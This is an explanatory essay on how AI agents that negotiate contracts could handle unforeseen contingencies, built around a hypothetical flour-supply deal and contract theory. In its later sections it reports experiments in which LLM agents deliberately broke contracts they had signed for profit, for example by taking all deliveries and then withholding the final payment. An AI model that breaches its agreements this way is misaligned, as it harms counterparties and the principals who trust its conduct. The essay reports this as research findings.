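# How AI agents negotiating with each other should handle unforeseen contingencies

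## What is an unforeseen contingency in a deal between AI agents?

An AI agent is software that acts on somebody's behalf. In trade, it searches for offers, bargains, signs, orders and pays. Newer agents run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, so they can bargain in ordinary language over any term that can be put into words. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its counterpart is the agent on the other side of the deal. A contract is the set of promises the two sides agree on.

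AI agents have begun to make deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees and closed 186 deals without asking anyone to approve them. In June 2026, the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced that two agents, each incorporated as a legal entity, had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo (Unchained, *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian Contract*). Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators that make binding deals with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026).

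A contingency is an event or state of the world that affects what a deal costs or is worth, such as a strike, a new tax or a bad harvest. Contingencies are more likely to affect a supply contract that runs for months than a one-off sale of a second-hand snowboard. Economists call real contracts incomplete because they don't specify what each side must do in every contingency. *Incomplete Contracts and Opportunism* (2025) gives the example of a passenger who agrees to pay for a trip to the airport, but on arrival the driver cannot charge the card. The two had agreed on the ride and the payment, but not on what to do if the charge failed.

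An unforeseen contingency is, more narrowly, one that neither side had in mind when they made the deal. The failed card payment probably does not qualify, since most drivers know that card readers fail. Much of the difficulty lies in telling foreseen contingencies from unforeseen ones, and the economics literature helps less than one might expect. Tirole (1999) surveyed that literature in *Incomplete Contracts* and found no clear definition of "incomplete contract". In practice, the term meant that the modeller had ruled out some contracts by assumption.

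An invented deal makes the distinctions easier to test. A cafe chain's agent buys flour from a mill's agent at 10 dollars a sack, delivered weekly for a year. A sack is worth 16 dollars to the chain and costs the mill 7 dollars to produce and deliver, so the chain gains 6 dollars on each sack and the mill gains 3 dollars.

### Where the gaps come from

Economists usually give one or more of three reasons for gaps in a contract, and Tirole lists all three. The parties may not have thought of an event. They may have thought of it but found it too costly to write down along with everything else that could happen. Or they may have left it out because a court could not check whether it had occurred.

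The flour contract could have gaps of all three kinds. Both agents might know that vans break down, cafes close for repairs and sacks sometimes arrive damp, and still judge that a clause for each is not worth the trouble. Small contracts are especially prone to this. Fortune (2021) described how Pactum, whose software was already negotiating for Walmart, targeted supplier contracts too small to get much attention from a big company's negotiators. Pactum now reports more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at the manufacturer Honeywell alone, and probably nobody has thought through what could go wrong in each of them.

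Changes in the mill's costs are a different problem because they are easy to foresee but hard to check. A clause that ties the price to those costs takes one line, but the mill keeps the books. If its agent reports that a sack now costs 13 dollars, the chain's agent cannot check the figure, and a court may not be able to either. Contract theory calls such a cost "not verifiable", meaning that nobody can prove it to the outsider who enforces the contract. More careful drafting does not fix this kind of gap, but a public price index might.

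The remaining contingencies are events that nobody thought of. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) separates the "ink costs" of writing a clause from the "search costs" of working out what the contract implies, terms he takes from the economist Benjamin Klein. In his model, a buyer and a seller start from an available design, such as an industry standard. They know that it may turn out to be the wrong one, but not in what way. They are, in his words, "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". Either can put more effort into thinking before signing. In his example, anyone can foresee that the price of oil may rise, yet two parties may sign a contract without thinking of it and so fail to tie their own price to it. Tirole measures how incomplete a contract is by the probability that the parties will later have to alter the design they wrote down.

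An earlier draft, *Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2007), went further and called the distinction between foreseen and unforeseen contingencies "partly semantic", because every contingency can be foreseen with enough effort. That description fits LLM agents fairly well. A model trained on a large share of the world's writing can, if asked, list dozens of ways a flour delivery might go wrong, including contaminated grain. Whether it does so before signing depends on its instructions and on how much computation its principal will pay for. Such an agent could therefore probably foresee most events, but will probably still fail to foresee many of them. This is an inference from how companies train the models, and it would take an experiment to show how often it holds.

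The line between foreseen and unforeseen events may be partly semantic, but it affects what the price shows about who agreed to bear a risk. Suppose the mill's agent considered a rise in costs and asked for 10 dollars where it would otherwise have taken 9.50. The chain has then paid the mill to carry that risk, and the mill has little reason to complain when costs go up. If neither side considered a rise in costs, the price includes no payment for that risk and is weak evidence of who was supposed to bear it.

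### Unforeseen and indescribable

Parties may also expect an event without being able to describe it, which Tirole distinguishes from failing to foresee it. In his 1999 example, a research unit works on an invention for a user. Neither can describe the invention in advance, because it hasn't been found yet, but both know that a success would be worth V to the user. They can still write a contract that works. When the research is done, the research unit describes a technique, and the user either accepts it and pays an agreed share of V or rejects it and pays nothing. The contract forbids further bargaining.

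The user will accept a technique worth V, because paying only a share of V leaves it with a gain, and will turn down a worthless one. The research unit ends up with the same reward as if the contract had described the invention from the start. This result depends heavily on the ban on further bargaining. Without the ban, the user can refuse a good technique, pretend it is useless, and then bargain for it again. If the two split the gains evenly in that second round, the research unit can never get more than half of V.

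Tirole concludes that unforeseen contingencies are a poor foundation for the standard models. The parties in those models maximise their expected payoff, so they must at least know which payoffs are possible, even if they cannot tell how any of them would come about. This argument is hard to answer as a criticism of the models, but it is weaker as a description of trade, because two agents that never considered a cost of 13 dollars a sack do not include the resulting payoff in their calculations.

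The research example shows that a term can refer to an effect and leave the cause open. The two agents in the flour deal could agree on a new price for any week when flour elsewhere costs more than 12 dollars a sack. That term would apply if a war, a crop disease or a rail strike raised the price, even if neither agent had thought of those causes. Foreseeing an event is therefore separate from having a term that covers it.

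### What a gap looks like when it opens

When an event occurs, the agents have to work out what the contract now requires, and they can get stuck in two ways. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both. It treats a contract as a constraint on how the two sides may behave over the life of the deal. A pair of strategies complies if it satisfies the constraint with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for bad luck.

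A contract is under-specified if its constraint allows more than one way to behave. The flour contract requires a delivery every week. If the usual day is a public holiday, delivering the day before or the day after would satisfy the contract, though one of these may leave the cafes without bread. Sometimes the constraint may be impossible to satisfy, which is called unanticipated unsatisfiability. If floods cut the only road between the mill and the cafes for a month, neither agent can arrange a weekly delivery, and the contract does not specify what to do instead.

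Under-specification is often harmless, as when the flour contract leaves the mill free to choose its driver. It matters when the choice left open moves a loss from one side to the other.

Neither definition fits a case where the terms are clear and the mill can keep them, but only at a cost that nobody had imagined. Taken literally, "10 dollars a sack" applies whatever flour costs to make, so the contract has no gap. But if the price was only meant for the conditions that both sides took for granted, the contract leaves open what happens once those conditions are gone. The formal definition doesn't determine which reading is right, because it applies only after somebody has chosen a reading and translated the words into a constraint.

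### Some borderline cases

An event of a known kind can arguably be unforeseen if its size is unheard of. Suppose both agents have seen wheat prices move by a fifth in a year, and then prices triple. A mill that can live with a fixed price through a rise of a fifth may go bankrupt when prices triple, so the parties needed to have the size of the change in mind. One could argue instead that the tripling was foreseen, because the parties expected wheat prices to change. Even if it was unforeseen, a clause that passes on half of any rise in a wheat index would cover it, perhaps with results that both sides would find strange.

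Now suppose that the mill's agent had read, before signing, that a costly new food rule was on its way, and kept quiet. The rule takes the chain completely by surprise, but it is not an unforeseen contingency, because the mill's agent had it in mind. Tirole's 2008 paper, citing the economist Kathryn Spier, gives one reason for such silence. A party that knows of a risk may avoid asking for a clause about it, because asking would suggest that the risk is likely. The written contract would look the same if the party had honestly overlooked the risk.

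Trading through an agent adds a complication because the agent may not know everything its principal knows. The owner of the cafe chain may plan to close half the branches in spring but never mention it in the agent's instructions, and the agent then signs for a full year of flour in good faith. It makes sense to treat principal and agent as one side and count the closures as foreseen. Otherwise a principal could make any known risk count as unforeseen by keeping it from the agent.

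### The flour contract after a surprise

Three months into the contract, the food regulator discovers a new toxin in stored grain and orders every mill in the region to heat-treat its flour. Neither the agents nor their principals had considered anything like this. The mill's cost rises from 7 to 13 dollars a sack. Another supplier would now charge the chain 15 dollars a sack, delivered. A sack is still worth 16 dollars to the chain.

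Each side's outside option, which is what it would get without the other, also matters. The chain can buy elsewhere at 15 dollars and still gain 1 dollar. We assume the mill has no other customer for these sacks, so it makes nothing without the deal. The table shows what each side gains or loses on a sack. Its last row assumes that nobody pays damages, meaning compensation for a broken contract.

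| Dollars a sack | Cafe chain | Mill | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event, delivery at 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| After the event, delivery at 10 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| After the event, deal ended without damages | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the two sides carry on, the heat treatment costs them a combined 6 dollars a sack. Ending the deal costs them another 2, because the chain then pays 15 dollars for flour that the mill could supply for 13. The contract price doesn't affect these totals, since it only moves money between them. But the two sides want opposite things, because delivery at the old price leaves the chain 5 dollars a sack better off than ending the deal would, and the mill 3 dollars worse off.

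Anyone can look up the regulator's order, but the figure of 13 dollars is recorded in the mill's accounts. Delivery is still possible, but the agents wrote nothing about whether heat-treated flour is the product they agreed on, or who pays for a treatment that becomes legally required halfway through the year.

The agents could respond in any of these ways:

- Perform. The mill delivers treated flour at 10 dollars and takes the loss.
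- Fill the gap. The agents, or an outsider such as a court, supply the missing term without striking a new bargain. They might use a default rule, which is a term that applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise.
- Renegotiate. Both sides agree to change the price, the quantity or the length of the contract, at the risk that one of them uses the other's dependence to extract better terms (economists call this hold-up).
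- Ask the principal. One or both agents put the question to the people they act for, and wait.
- Exit. The deal ends, the chain buys at 15 dollars and the mill stops delivering.

An agent can combine several of these. The mill's agent might deliver this week's sacks at the old price while it asks its principal whether to seek a new one. It can keep delivering or stop without anyone's consent, but it can change the price only if the chain's agent agrees.

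## Can AI agents write contracts that cover everything?

The cafe chain and the mill would have little to argue about if their contract had set a price for heat-treated flour. Human negotiators rarely write terms for such unlikely events, because each clause takes hours to write and most never apply. An AI agent can draft a clause in seconds, so two agents could perhaps keep adding clauses until the contract covers every event.

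In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make the economic case for expecting a large change. The title refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets is costly. People have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that others keep them. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents could do all of this at very low marginal cost.

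They also expect bargaining to change. People want to finish a negotiation because their time is scarce, whereas agents are limited mainly by computation. An agent can therefore start earlier, run many negotiations at once and keep each one going for longer. In their example, an agent begins negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. By the same reasoning, the two flour agents could work through a thousand possible disruptions before signing, which a sales manager at a mill would not have time to do.

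Shahidi and colleagues do not predict complete contracts. One reason is that a principal cannot tell its agent what to do in every edge case, partly because people cannot fully state their preferences and partly because the agent may misread what they do state. The difficulty grows with the number of things the principal cares about. Somebody selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, but a buyer also cares about schools, commuting, safety and many other things. The owner of the cafe chain may never have considered what a week without bread would cost her in lost customers. Until her agent has some idea of that figure, it cannot sensibly agree on compensation for a missed delivery, even if it can easily write the clause.

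### The cost of one more clause

*AI and the law* (2024) gives the usual explanation of why contracts don't cover everything, using the sale of a used van as an example. The buyer, Quincy, can hire an attorney to write terms for the many things that might go wrong with the van. The first few clauses deal with the most likely disputes and save him the most money. Each further clause saves him less and covers events that are harder to predict and specify. Quincy stops when the next clause would cost more than it saves, so his contract is probably incomplete.

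Lawyers explain the choice between vague standards and precise rules in a similar way. *Rational Contract Design* (Thomas, 2023) summarises the traditional theory, in which the parties balance the "front-end" costs of making the contract against the "back-end" costs of enforcing it. On either account, parties specify more when drafting is cheaper. This might suggest that when drafting costs are tiny, the gaps in the contract must be tiny too.

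*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) presents a model in which even a very small cost before signing makes the best contract coarse, meaning that it divides a continuous range of conduct into a limited number of tiers and treats everything within a tier alike. Costs of proof that arise after signing do not have this effect, however large they are.

The model has a purchaser and a contractor. The contractor knows how productive it is, but the purchaser doesn't. The contractor can choose any level of effort on a continuous scale. The purchaser offers a menu of promised effort levels, each with its own payment. It also chooses an "evidence structure", which determines which levels of effort it can later tell apart in front of an arbitrator. If the purchaser can prove that the contractor didn't do what it promised, the contractor pays a large fine. Otherwise the arbitrator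 treats the promise as kept. The contractor will therefore choose the easiest level of effort that the purchaser can't prove is different from the promised one.

Distinguishing between cases in a contract costs money. The front-end costs include foreseeing what may happen, working out the right obligation for each case and finding words that a court will understand. In the simplest version of the model, the purchaser pays a rate κ for all the pairs of effort levels that the contract distinguishes, whether or not any of them ever matters.

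The flour contract shows why this leads to tiers. Suppose the price depends on how late in the day a delivery arrives. The contract currently sets one price for all arrival times within a band of width *t*, and the agents consider splitting the band in half. They would then have to distinguish every time in the earlier half from every time in the later half. The number of such pairs grows with the square of *t*, and the cost of the split is κ*t*²/4.

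As the band's width *t* shrinks, the benefit of splitting it falls faster than the cost. The old terms were already nearly right for every arrival time in the band, and close to an optimum an error of size *t* reduces the deal's value by only about *t*². The split also helps only with deliveries that fall inside the band, and their share is roughly proportional to *t*. The benefit is therefore at most *ct*³, where *c* is a constant that depends on the deal. If the agents halve the width of the band, the cost of the next split falls to a quarter but the benefit falls to an eighth. A split can be worthwhile only when *t* is greater than κ/(4*c*). This threshold is above zero for any positive κ, so the agents will stop splitting at some point even if drafting costs very little.

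In this model, the purchaser could buy a fully detailed contract for a finite and possibly trivial sum, but it would not be worth the price. If the scale of effort runs from 0 to 1, a contract with *K* evenly spaced levels costs (κ/2) × (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), which never exceeds κ/2. This answers an objection that Tirole raised in 1999 against earlier models, which assumed a fixed cost for each clause. That assumption made a fully detailed contract infinitely expensive, yet many real contracts, such as piece rates for workers, cover a continuous range in one line.

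Cheaper drafting leads to a contract with more tiers, and we can estimate how many from one of the paper's examples. The best number of tiers in that example differs from 1 + β²/(12ακ) by at most one, where β measures how fast extra effort becomes more burdensome and α measures how strongly the burden depends on the contractor's productivity. With α and β both equal to 1 and κ equal to 1/32, the best contract has four tiers. If we cut κ to a hundredth of that, the formula gives 267 or 268. A contract with 268 tiers may be close enough to complete for any practical purpose, so the theorem is less discouraging for AI agents than it first appears.

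The limit Corrao and colleagues derive for the number of tiers doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. This may explain why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases like "best efforts" and "reasonable care". It also suggests that agents will not necessarily write contracts with more tiers as their principals trust them with larger deals.

However, the purchaser in the model knows from the start the full range of possible effort and how likely each type of contractor is, so nothing unforeseen happens. The theorem shows that contracts are coarse even with perfect foresight, and applying it to unforeseen events like the grain toxin is an inference.

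### Paying for proof, and paying before the talks

Back-end costs arise after the contractor has acted, when the purchaser has to observe and prove what it did. The purchaser pays to prove only what actually happened, so the expected cost of proof in effect adds to the price of each level of effort. This changes which levels are worth having and what the purchaser pays for them, but it gives no reason to group neighbouring levels together. When Corrao and colleagues remove the front-end costs, the best contract generally covers a continuous range of effort.

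*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. If language models lower front-end costs, contracts should become more complete, and agents might write clauses for edge cases that people would never think to include. Rinehart doubts that this will happen so easily, because agents may run out of computation before they cover every contingency, and because courts are unlikely to accept data logs, model weights or a model's own explanations as proof of a breach.

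Rinehart's worry about proof need not conflict with the theorem, in which costs of proof don't make contracts less complete. The theorem concerns evidence that a party can get by paying for it, whereas Rinehart has in mind evidence that a court may not accept however much a party spends. The mill's own record of its costs may be such evidence.

Rinehart also notes that US states prohibit anyone but a lawyer from drafting contracts for other people, and suspects that a court would throw out a contract drafted by two agents. Large companies nevertheless use AI negotiators to make binding deals with suppliers, though those deals may be simpler than the contracts Rinehart has in mind.

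*Costly Coasian Contracts* finds that costs the parties must pay before they negotiate can leave a contract incomplete, or prevent one entirely, "regardless of their relative size". Suppose the chain's agent would have to spend 2 dollars on computation to study grain safety before it could propose a good clause, and the clause would be worth 3 dollars to the two sides together. The 2 dollars would already be spent when they bargained, so if they split the 3 dollars evenly, the chain would get back 1.50 and lose 50 cents. Expecting this, its agent does not do the research. Cheaper computation makes this less likely, but even a small cost can be too much if the chain expects to keep only a small share of the gain.

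### Writing payoffs into the contract instead of events

Perhaps the agents do not need to describe the toxin. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs, and how likely each one is, can do as well as if they had described every event in advance, provided they have a procedure that reveals the true payoffs after the event. The same idea underlies Tirole's example of the research unit, in which the user accepts or rejects a technique that nobody could describe beforehand.

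In the flour contract, the mill's agent might announce, after any event, what a sack now costs the mill, and a formula in the contract would turn that figure into a price. The chain's agent could accept the announcement or challenge it. If it challenged, the mill would pay a fine and then have to accept or refuse an offer to sell extra sacks at a test price.

Suppose the mill's agent announces a cost of 13 dollars but the true cost is 9, and the test price is 11. The mill gains 2 dollars on each extra sack, so it accepts, which shows that the announcement was false, and the chain receives the fine. If the cost really is 13, the mill refuses to sell at 11, and the chain pays a fine for a groundless challenge. With large enough fines, the mill's agent announces the truth and the chain's agent never challenges it, even though the contract doesn't mention toxins, wars or strikes.

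The chain's agent must know the mill's true cost to know when to challenge, even though no court could verify that cost. That may be realistic for two firms that have traded for years, but less so for two agents that met last week. Corrao and colleagues add the practical objection that a party usually cannot establish a breach just by claiming a loss, so a contract written in terms of payoffs still needs evidence about conduct.

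Renegotiation creates a more basic difficulty. Suppose an extra sack is worth 16 dollars to the chain. If the mill refuses the test offer of 11 dollars, both sides can see that they are passing up a profitable sale and will be tempted to make a new bargain. If they split the gain evenly, a mill with a cost of 9 dollars will get 12.50 for each sack. That mill now does better by refusing the test offer, and an honest mill with a cost of 13 dollars would refuse it too, so the chain learns nothing about the mill's cost from a refusal.

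The agents could repair this test by raising the price to 12.75. Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) and Ilya Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) describe settings in which no such repair works. A buyer will need one of a great many versions of a product, but nobody can predict or describe the right one in advance. Some of the others are worthless, and some are ruinously expensive to make. A contract that names a version now will almost certainly name the wrong one. If the contract lets one side choose later, that side can threaten to insist on a worthless or ruinous version unless the other side pays it to back down.

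As the number of versions grows, the best contract becomes no better than having none. This result depends on both complexity and renegotiation. If the parties could bind themselves never to reopen the terms, Maskin and Tirole's procedure would work again. Maskin and Tirole also argue that renegotiation does less damage when the parties dislike risk. Neither side has refuted the other, and they disagree largely about which assumptions describe real trading partners. Principals who use AI agents may be able to choose whether to allow renegotiation, because they could put their contract into software that executes it automatically and accepts no amendments. They would then be bound by its terms even if something unforeseen happened.

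### Events that neither agent has in mind

The parties in Maskin and Tirole's model know the range of possible payoffs, though not what will happen. A party that is unaware of an event may not know even that range, and economists have found it surprisingly hard to model such a party. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that the usual tools cannot represent unawareness.

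Those tools start from a list of all possible states of the world. An agent knows something if it is true in every state that the agent considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini ask what it would mean for an agent to be unaware of, say, a toxin in stored grain, and they propose three conditions:

- If the agent is unaware of something, it does not know it, and it does not know that it does not know it.
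- The agent can never know that it is unaware of the toxin, since knowing this would require it to have the toxin in mind.
- If the agent is unaware of the toxin, it is also unaware of its own unawareness of the toxin.

These seemingly harmless conditions conflict with the standard assumption that an agent knows whatever is true in every state. Under the second condition, there is no state in which the agent knows that it is unaware of the toxin. Because this is true in every state, the agent must know it. But if the agent is unaware of the toxin, the other two conditions imply that it does not know this. The conditions and the assumption can therefore all hold only if the agent is never unaware of anything.

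Giving an event a very small probability in an ordinary model therefore doesn't make it an unforeseen contingency, because the agents in the model have already allowed for it. The same is true of shocks in a simulated market when the designers draw them from a distribution that the agents plan around.

Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* avoids the problem, because its parties know that they are unaware of something. It also leads to the unexpected conclusion that parties may think too much before they sign and make the contract too complete. Suppose a flaw in the flour contract would cost 1 dollar a sack to fix later, but the mill could use the chain's dependence to charge 4 dollars for agreeing to the change. The chain will pay up to 4 dollars, multiplied by the probability of a flaw, to look for one before signing. Finding a flaw saves the two sides together only 1 dollar, because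 the other 3 would merely have moved from the chain to the mill. Cheap computation reduces the waste on each clause, but it could also draw two agents into a long search for flaws that either might exploit.

A better or cheaper model would ease some of these limits much more than others. It would cut the cost of drafting and thinking ahead, so contracts could include more terms and more detailed ones. It might also help principals work out what they want. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent noticing that a house buyer keeps choosing homes near parks, though the buyer never mentioned green space. A more knowledgeable model would overlook fewer possible events, but it could not check that its list of them was complete. If both sides used the same model, their agents would probably miss many of the same events, though this is an inference.

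A better model would not make the mill's accounts verifiable, or stop two sides from reopening their deal when both would gain from it.

### What LLM agents actually write

The theory assumes that agents will write the best contract they can. Sajja and colleagues tested this with ContractSim, a simulated supply deal that LLM agents negotiate and then carry out. They define a contract as a constraint on both sides' behaviour, so they had a separate model translate each agreement into prices, delivery quantities, payments and any contingency clauses. They could then calculate how likely the two sides were to keep the agreement and how much each could expect to earn.

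In the main version, a customer with 200 dollars buys pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over 11 weeks. Six weeks are for payments, and the five between them are for cooking and delivery. The caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. Their prices may change, part of an order may not arrive, and some of the stock may spoil. In the most uncertain environments, mozzarella costs either 1 or 3 dollars with equal probability, between half and all of an order arrives, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the caterer's agent knows these odds.

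Judging the agents requires some idea of what a sensible one would do. Sajja and colleagues define three strategies for carrying out a contract:

- A rational complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract with a probability of at least 95%.
- A rational exploiter does whatever pays best against a complier. In this game, that mostly means paying nothing or delivering nothing.
- A rational conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops.

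They value each contract by what the two sides would expect to earn if both were conditional compliers. They also built two negotiators for comparison. One shares all its private information and finds the best possible contracts, which gives an upper limit. The other keeps its information private and follows a simple rule, lowering its demands towards its outside option as the deadline approaches. With the experiment's settings, it covers about 40% of the distance to its outside option in the first 1% of the available time.

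Three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, each played both roles against every model, including itself, three times in each of six environments. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. But about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off, in expectation, than no deal, and only 77.4% of all the contracts could be kept with the required probability of 95%.

The models had trouble mostly when uncertainty was high. In the four environments with little or no randomness, all nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. Only three of the nine did in the harder of the two highly uncertain environments, where the food was worth less to the customer and the caterer had less capital. The simple concession rule found some good deals there without sharing any private information, so such deals were available.

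Some of the mistakes had little to do with foresight. Depending on the model, 11% to 31% of the proposals from agents playing caterers were over the customer's budget or contained inconsistent sums. Agents in both roles also turned down offers and later settled for worse ones, which caterers did in 14% to 32% of the agreements.

The agents did not choose to add a contingency clause to any of the contracts. ContractSim supports three such clauses, which let a shortfall roll over to the next delivery, let the customer deduct its value from the next payment, or let the caterer make it up with other dishes. ContractSim also supports a clause that ends the deal after a breach. The caterer's agent knew that ingredients would go missing and could have asked for any of these terms in one sentence. According to the reference calculations, contracts with such clauses could have given both sides more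 for the same reliability.

When Sajja and colleagues told the agents to be wary of default and to "consider adding contingency clauses", the agents added more such clauses, but these did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep. The agents seem able to write contingency clauses but poor at choosing ones that fit the risks they face, although the experiment did not test this directly.

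Sajja and colleagues define completeness narrowly, as one minus the expected share of delivery periods that a contract spends in breach when both sides are conditional compliers. The average was 93.8% even without contingency clauses. A contract can therefore score highly because the caterer promises little enough to deliver in most weeks. Leaving this slack is a reasonable way to cope with uncertainty because it absorbs shocks from any source, but theories about describing every event tend to overlook it.

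### Whether the agents keep what they sign

A clause that covers an event is useful only if the agents follow it when the event occurs. For the second stage of ContractSim, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves so that bad bargaining could not distort the results. The contracts varied in how easy they were to keep and in which contingency clauses they included. LLM agents then carried them out against the rational strategies. There were 4,860 games, including all the comparison runs.

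The table shows what happened when the other side was a conditional complier, which would have kept the contract for as long as the model did. "Broke first" is the share of games in which the model violated the contract before the other side did. The customer's payoff includes any money left from its 200 dollars.

| Strategy | Broke first, as customer | Payoff, as customer | Broke first, as caterer | Payoff, as caterer |
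|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 347.1 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 355.8 | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 366.1 | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Conditional complier | 0.0% | 343.8 | 2.8% | 49.0 |

Defection was usually profitable. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most as a customer, typically by receiving all the food and then withholding the final payment. The exception was Gemini 3.6 Flash as a caterer, which broke some contracts but earned less than the conditional complier.

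The models defected about as often when a contract could be kept 95% of the time as when it could be kept 55% of the time, which suggests that they didn't break contracts because the terms were too hard to meet. Extra contingency clauses did not help. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classed 93.6% of the customers' defections as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the caterers', so many of the caterers' breaches were probably due to accidents or bad planning.

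A Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered everything it had promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then calculated that it would lose less by giving up those payments than by continuing to deliver, so it deliberately breached the contract. After the toxin, the mill's agent is in a similar position, because each sack of flour now costs 13 dollars to supply and brings in 10. The same calculation would lead it to stop delivering, unless damages or lost future business would cost it more.

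The models did at least protect themselves against an exploiter by no longer performing their side of the contract in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games, although Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 dollars as a caterer before it gave up on a customer who never paid.

These defection rates depend heavily on the agents' instructions. In the main experiment, the agents were instructed to maximise their own payoff, and nobody enforced the contract. Sajja and colleagues then added a sentence telling the agents to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to. In another version, they told the agents that they might lose future contracts with the same counterpart if they breached this one. These additions reduced defection from 16–90% of games to 2.8–13.1%. A general instruction to plan for several possible outcomes had no significant effect.

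Obeying the contract lowered the agents' payoffs. With both additions, the customers' payoffs fell towards those of the conditional complier, so they lost most of what they had gained by cheating. The caterers' payoffs ended up well below that benchmark. Caterers had the harder job because they had to buy ingredients under uncertainty, and they evidently did not know how to keep a contract at low cost. A principal who competes on price may therefore be tempted to leave such instructions out.

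Sajja and colleagues nevertheless argue that keeping a contract can be rational without a court or any prospect of future trade. Suppose the caterer can tell in advance how the customer's agent plans to behave. It will refuse to sign with an agent that plans to cheat if the loss would leave it worse off than no deal. The customer's agent then does best by planning to pay and sticking to the plan. They acknowledge that the argument does not cover every breach. A caterer may tolerate a small breach, and it cannot punish one that comes at the end. In one of the test contracts, the final payment was $6 out of $180. An agent that withholds it commits a small, late breach, and the caterer would probably have signed even if it had known of the plan.

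ContractSim comes closer than most experiments to testing agents on incomplete contracts, but it contains no unforeseen contingencies. The four clauses it supports deal with shortfalls and breaches that anyone in catering would expect, and every shock comes from a distribution that the caterer's agent already knows. Sajja and colleagues also told the agents to specify every price, delivery and payment, and left heavily incomplete contracts to later work. Agents that omit clauses for risks they know about will probably omit them for more obscure risks too, but this is an inference from the results.

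The rules also forbid any messages or renegotiation after signing. A caterer whose ingredients had tripled in price could not explain the problem or propose a new price for the remaining weeks, so it had to either perform at a loss or break the contract. If the agents had been able to talk, they might have avoided some of the breaches in the table by amending their contracts.

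## What should fill the gap when a contract is silent?

When two agents leave something out of their contract, contract law usually fills the gap with a default rule. An agent needs to know these rules before it signs, to judge which omissions are safe, and after something unforeseen happens, because they largely determine what each side would get in court.

### Two theories of default rules

Traditionally, the law supplies the term most parties would have chosen. Lawyers call this a majoritarian default. It saves effort, because parties who like the term can leave it out of the contract, and only those who want a different one have to write it.

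*Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) argues that a default should sometimes be a term that one side, or even both, would not want. This "penalty default" works against the better-informed side, which can avoid it only by raising the subject and revealing what it knows. The usual example is the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*, in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because it could not have expected that loss from an ordinary delay. Under this rule, a miller who would lose a lot from a delay has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

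A penalty default could help when the mill's agent knows that a costly food rule is coming and keeps quiet. If the default makes the mill pay for new rules, its agent has to ask for a clause to shift the cost, and the request alerts the chain. If the default makes the chain pay, the mill's agent does best to say nothing. Scholars dispute how often courts use penalty defaults. *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, a 2006 article by Eric Posner, argues that contract law has none.

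Penalty defaults are less useful when an event is truly unforeseen, because a penalty cannot make anyone reveal information that neither side has. At most, it gives one side a reason to search harder before signing, and some of that search may be wasted, as it is in Tirole's model. LLM agents may also not react to a penalty default at all, though there is only a little evidence for this. The caterers in ContractSim never chose to ask for a contingency clause, although only they knew the odds of a shortfall and they would be in breach if one occurred. But nobody enforced those contracts, so the penalty was weak.

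Under a majoritarian default, a court can at least ask what the two sides would have agreed on if they had thought of the event. In the grain toxin case, they would have wanted the mill to keep supplying the flour, because it can do so for 13 dollars a sack and the chain would otherwise pay 15. They would also have needed to agree on a price, which is harder for the court to infer because any price between 13 and 15 dollars leaves both better off than ending the deal without damages.

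Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, notes that gaps of this sort are common. A price only divides the gains, so no single price is the most efficient, and a court cannot fill the gap by looking for one that is. He explores filling it instead with the terms the parties would have reached given their relative bargaining power. The original flour contract gave the chain 6 dollars of gain a sack and the mill 3. If we take that as a rough measure of their bargaining power, the same two-to-one split after the toxin means a price of 14 dollars a sack, which leaves the chain 2 dollars of gain and the mill 1.

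One objection is that this rewards whoever was stronger to begin with. Stone, in *Democratic Defaults*, starts from the parties' own judgement instead. On this view, a default should be a neutral benchmark that helps the parties work out, after the event, how to fill the gap themselves, rather than an approximation of what they would have decided at signing. This may suit AI agents, which can reopen a discussion with almost no effort, but it requires more cooperation than the ContractSim agents showed.

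### Where a missing term comes from

A court starts with the contract's text and purpose, rather than with theories of default rules. It then looks at how the two sides have dealt with each other, then at the custom of the trade, and only then at what would be reasonable. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, ranks express terms first, then the parties' conduct under the present contract, then their conduct under earlier ones, and then trade custom.

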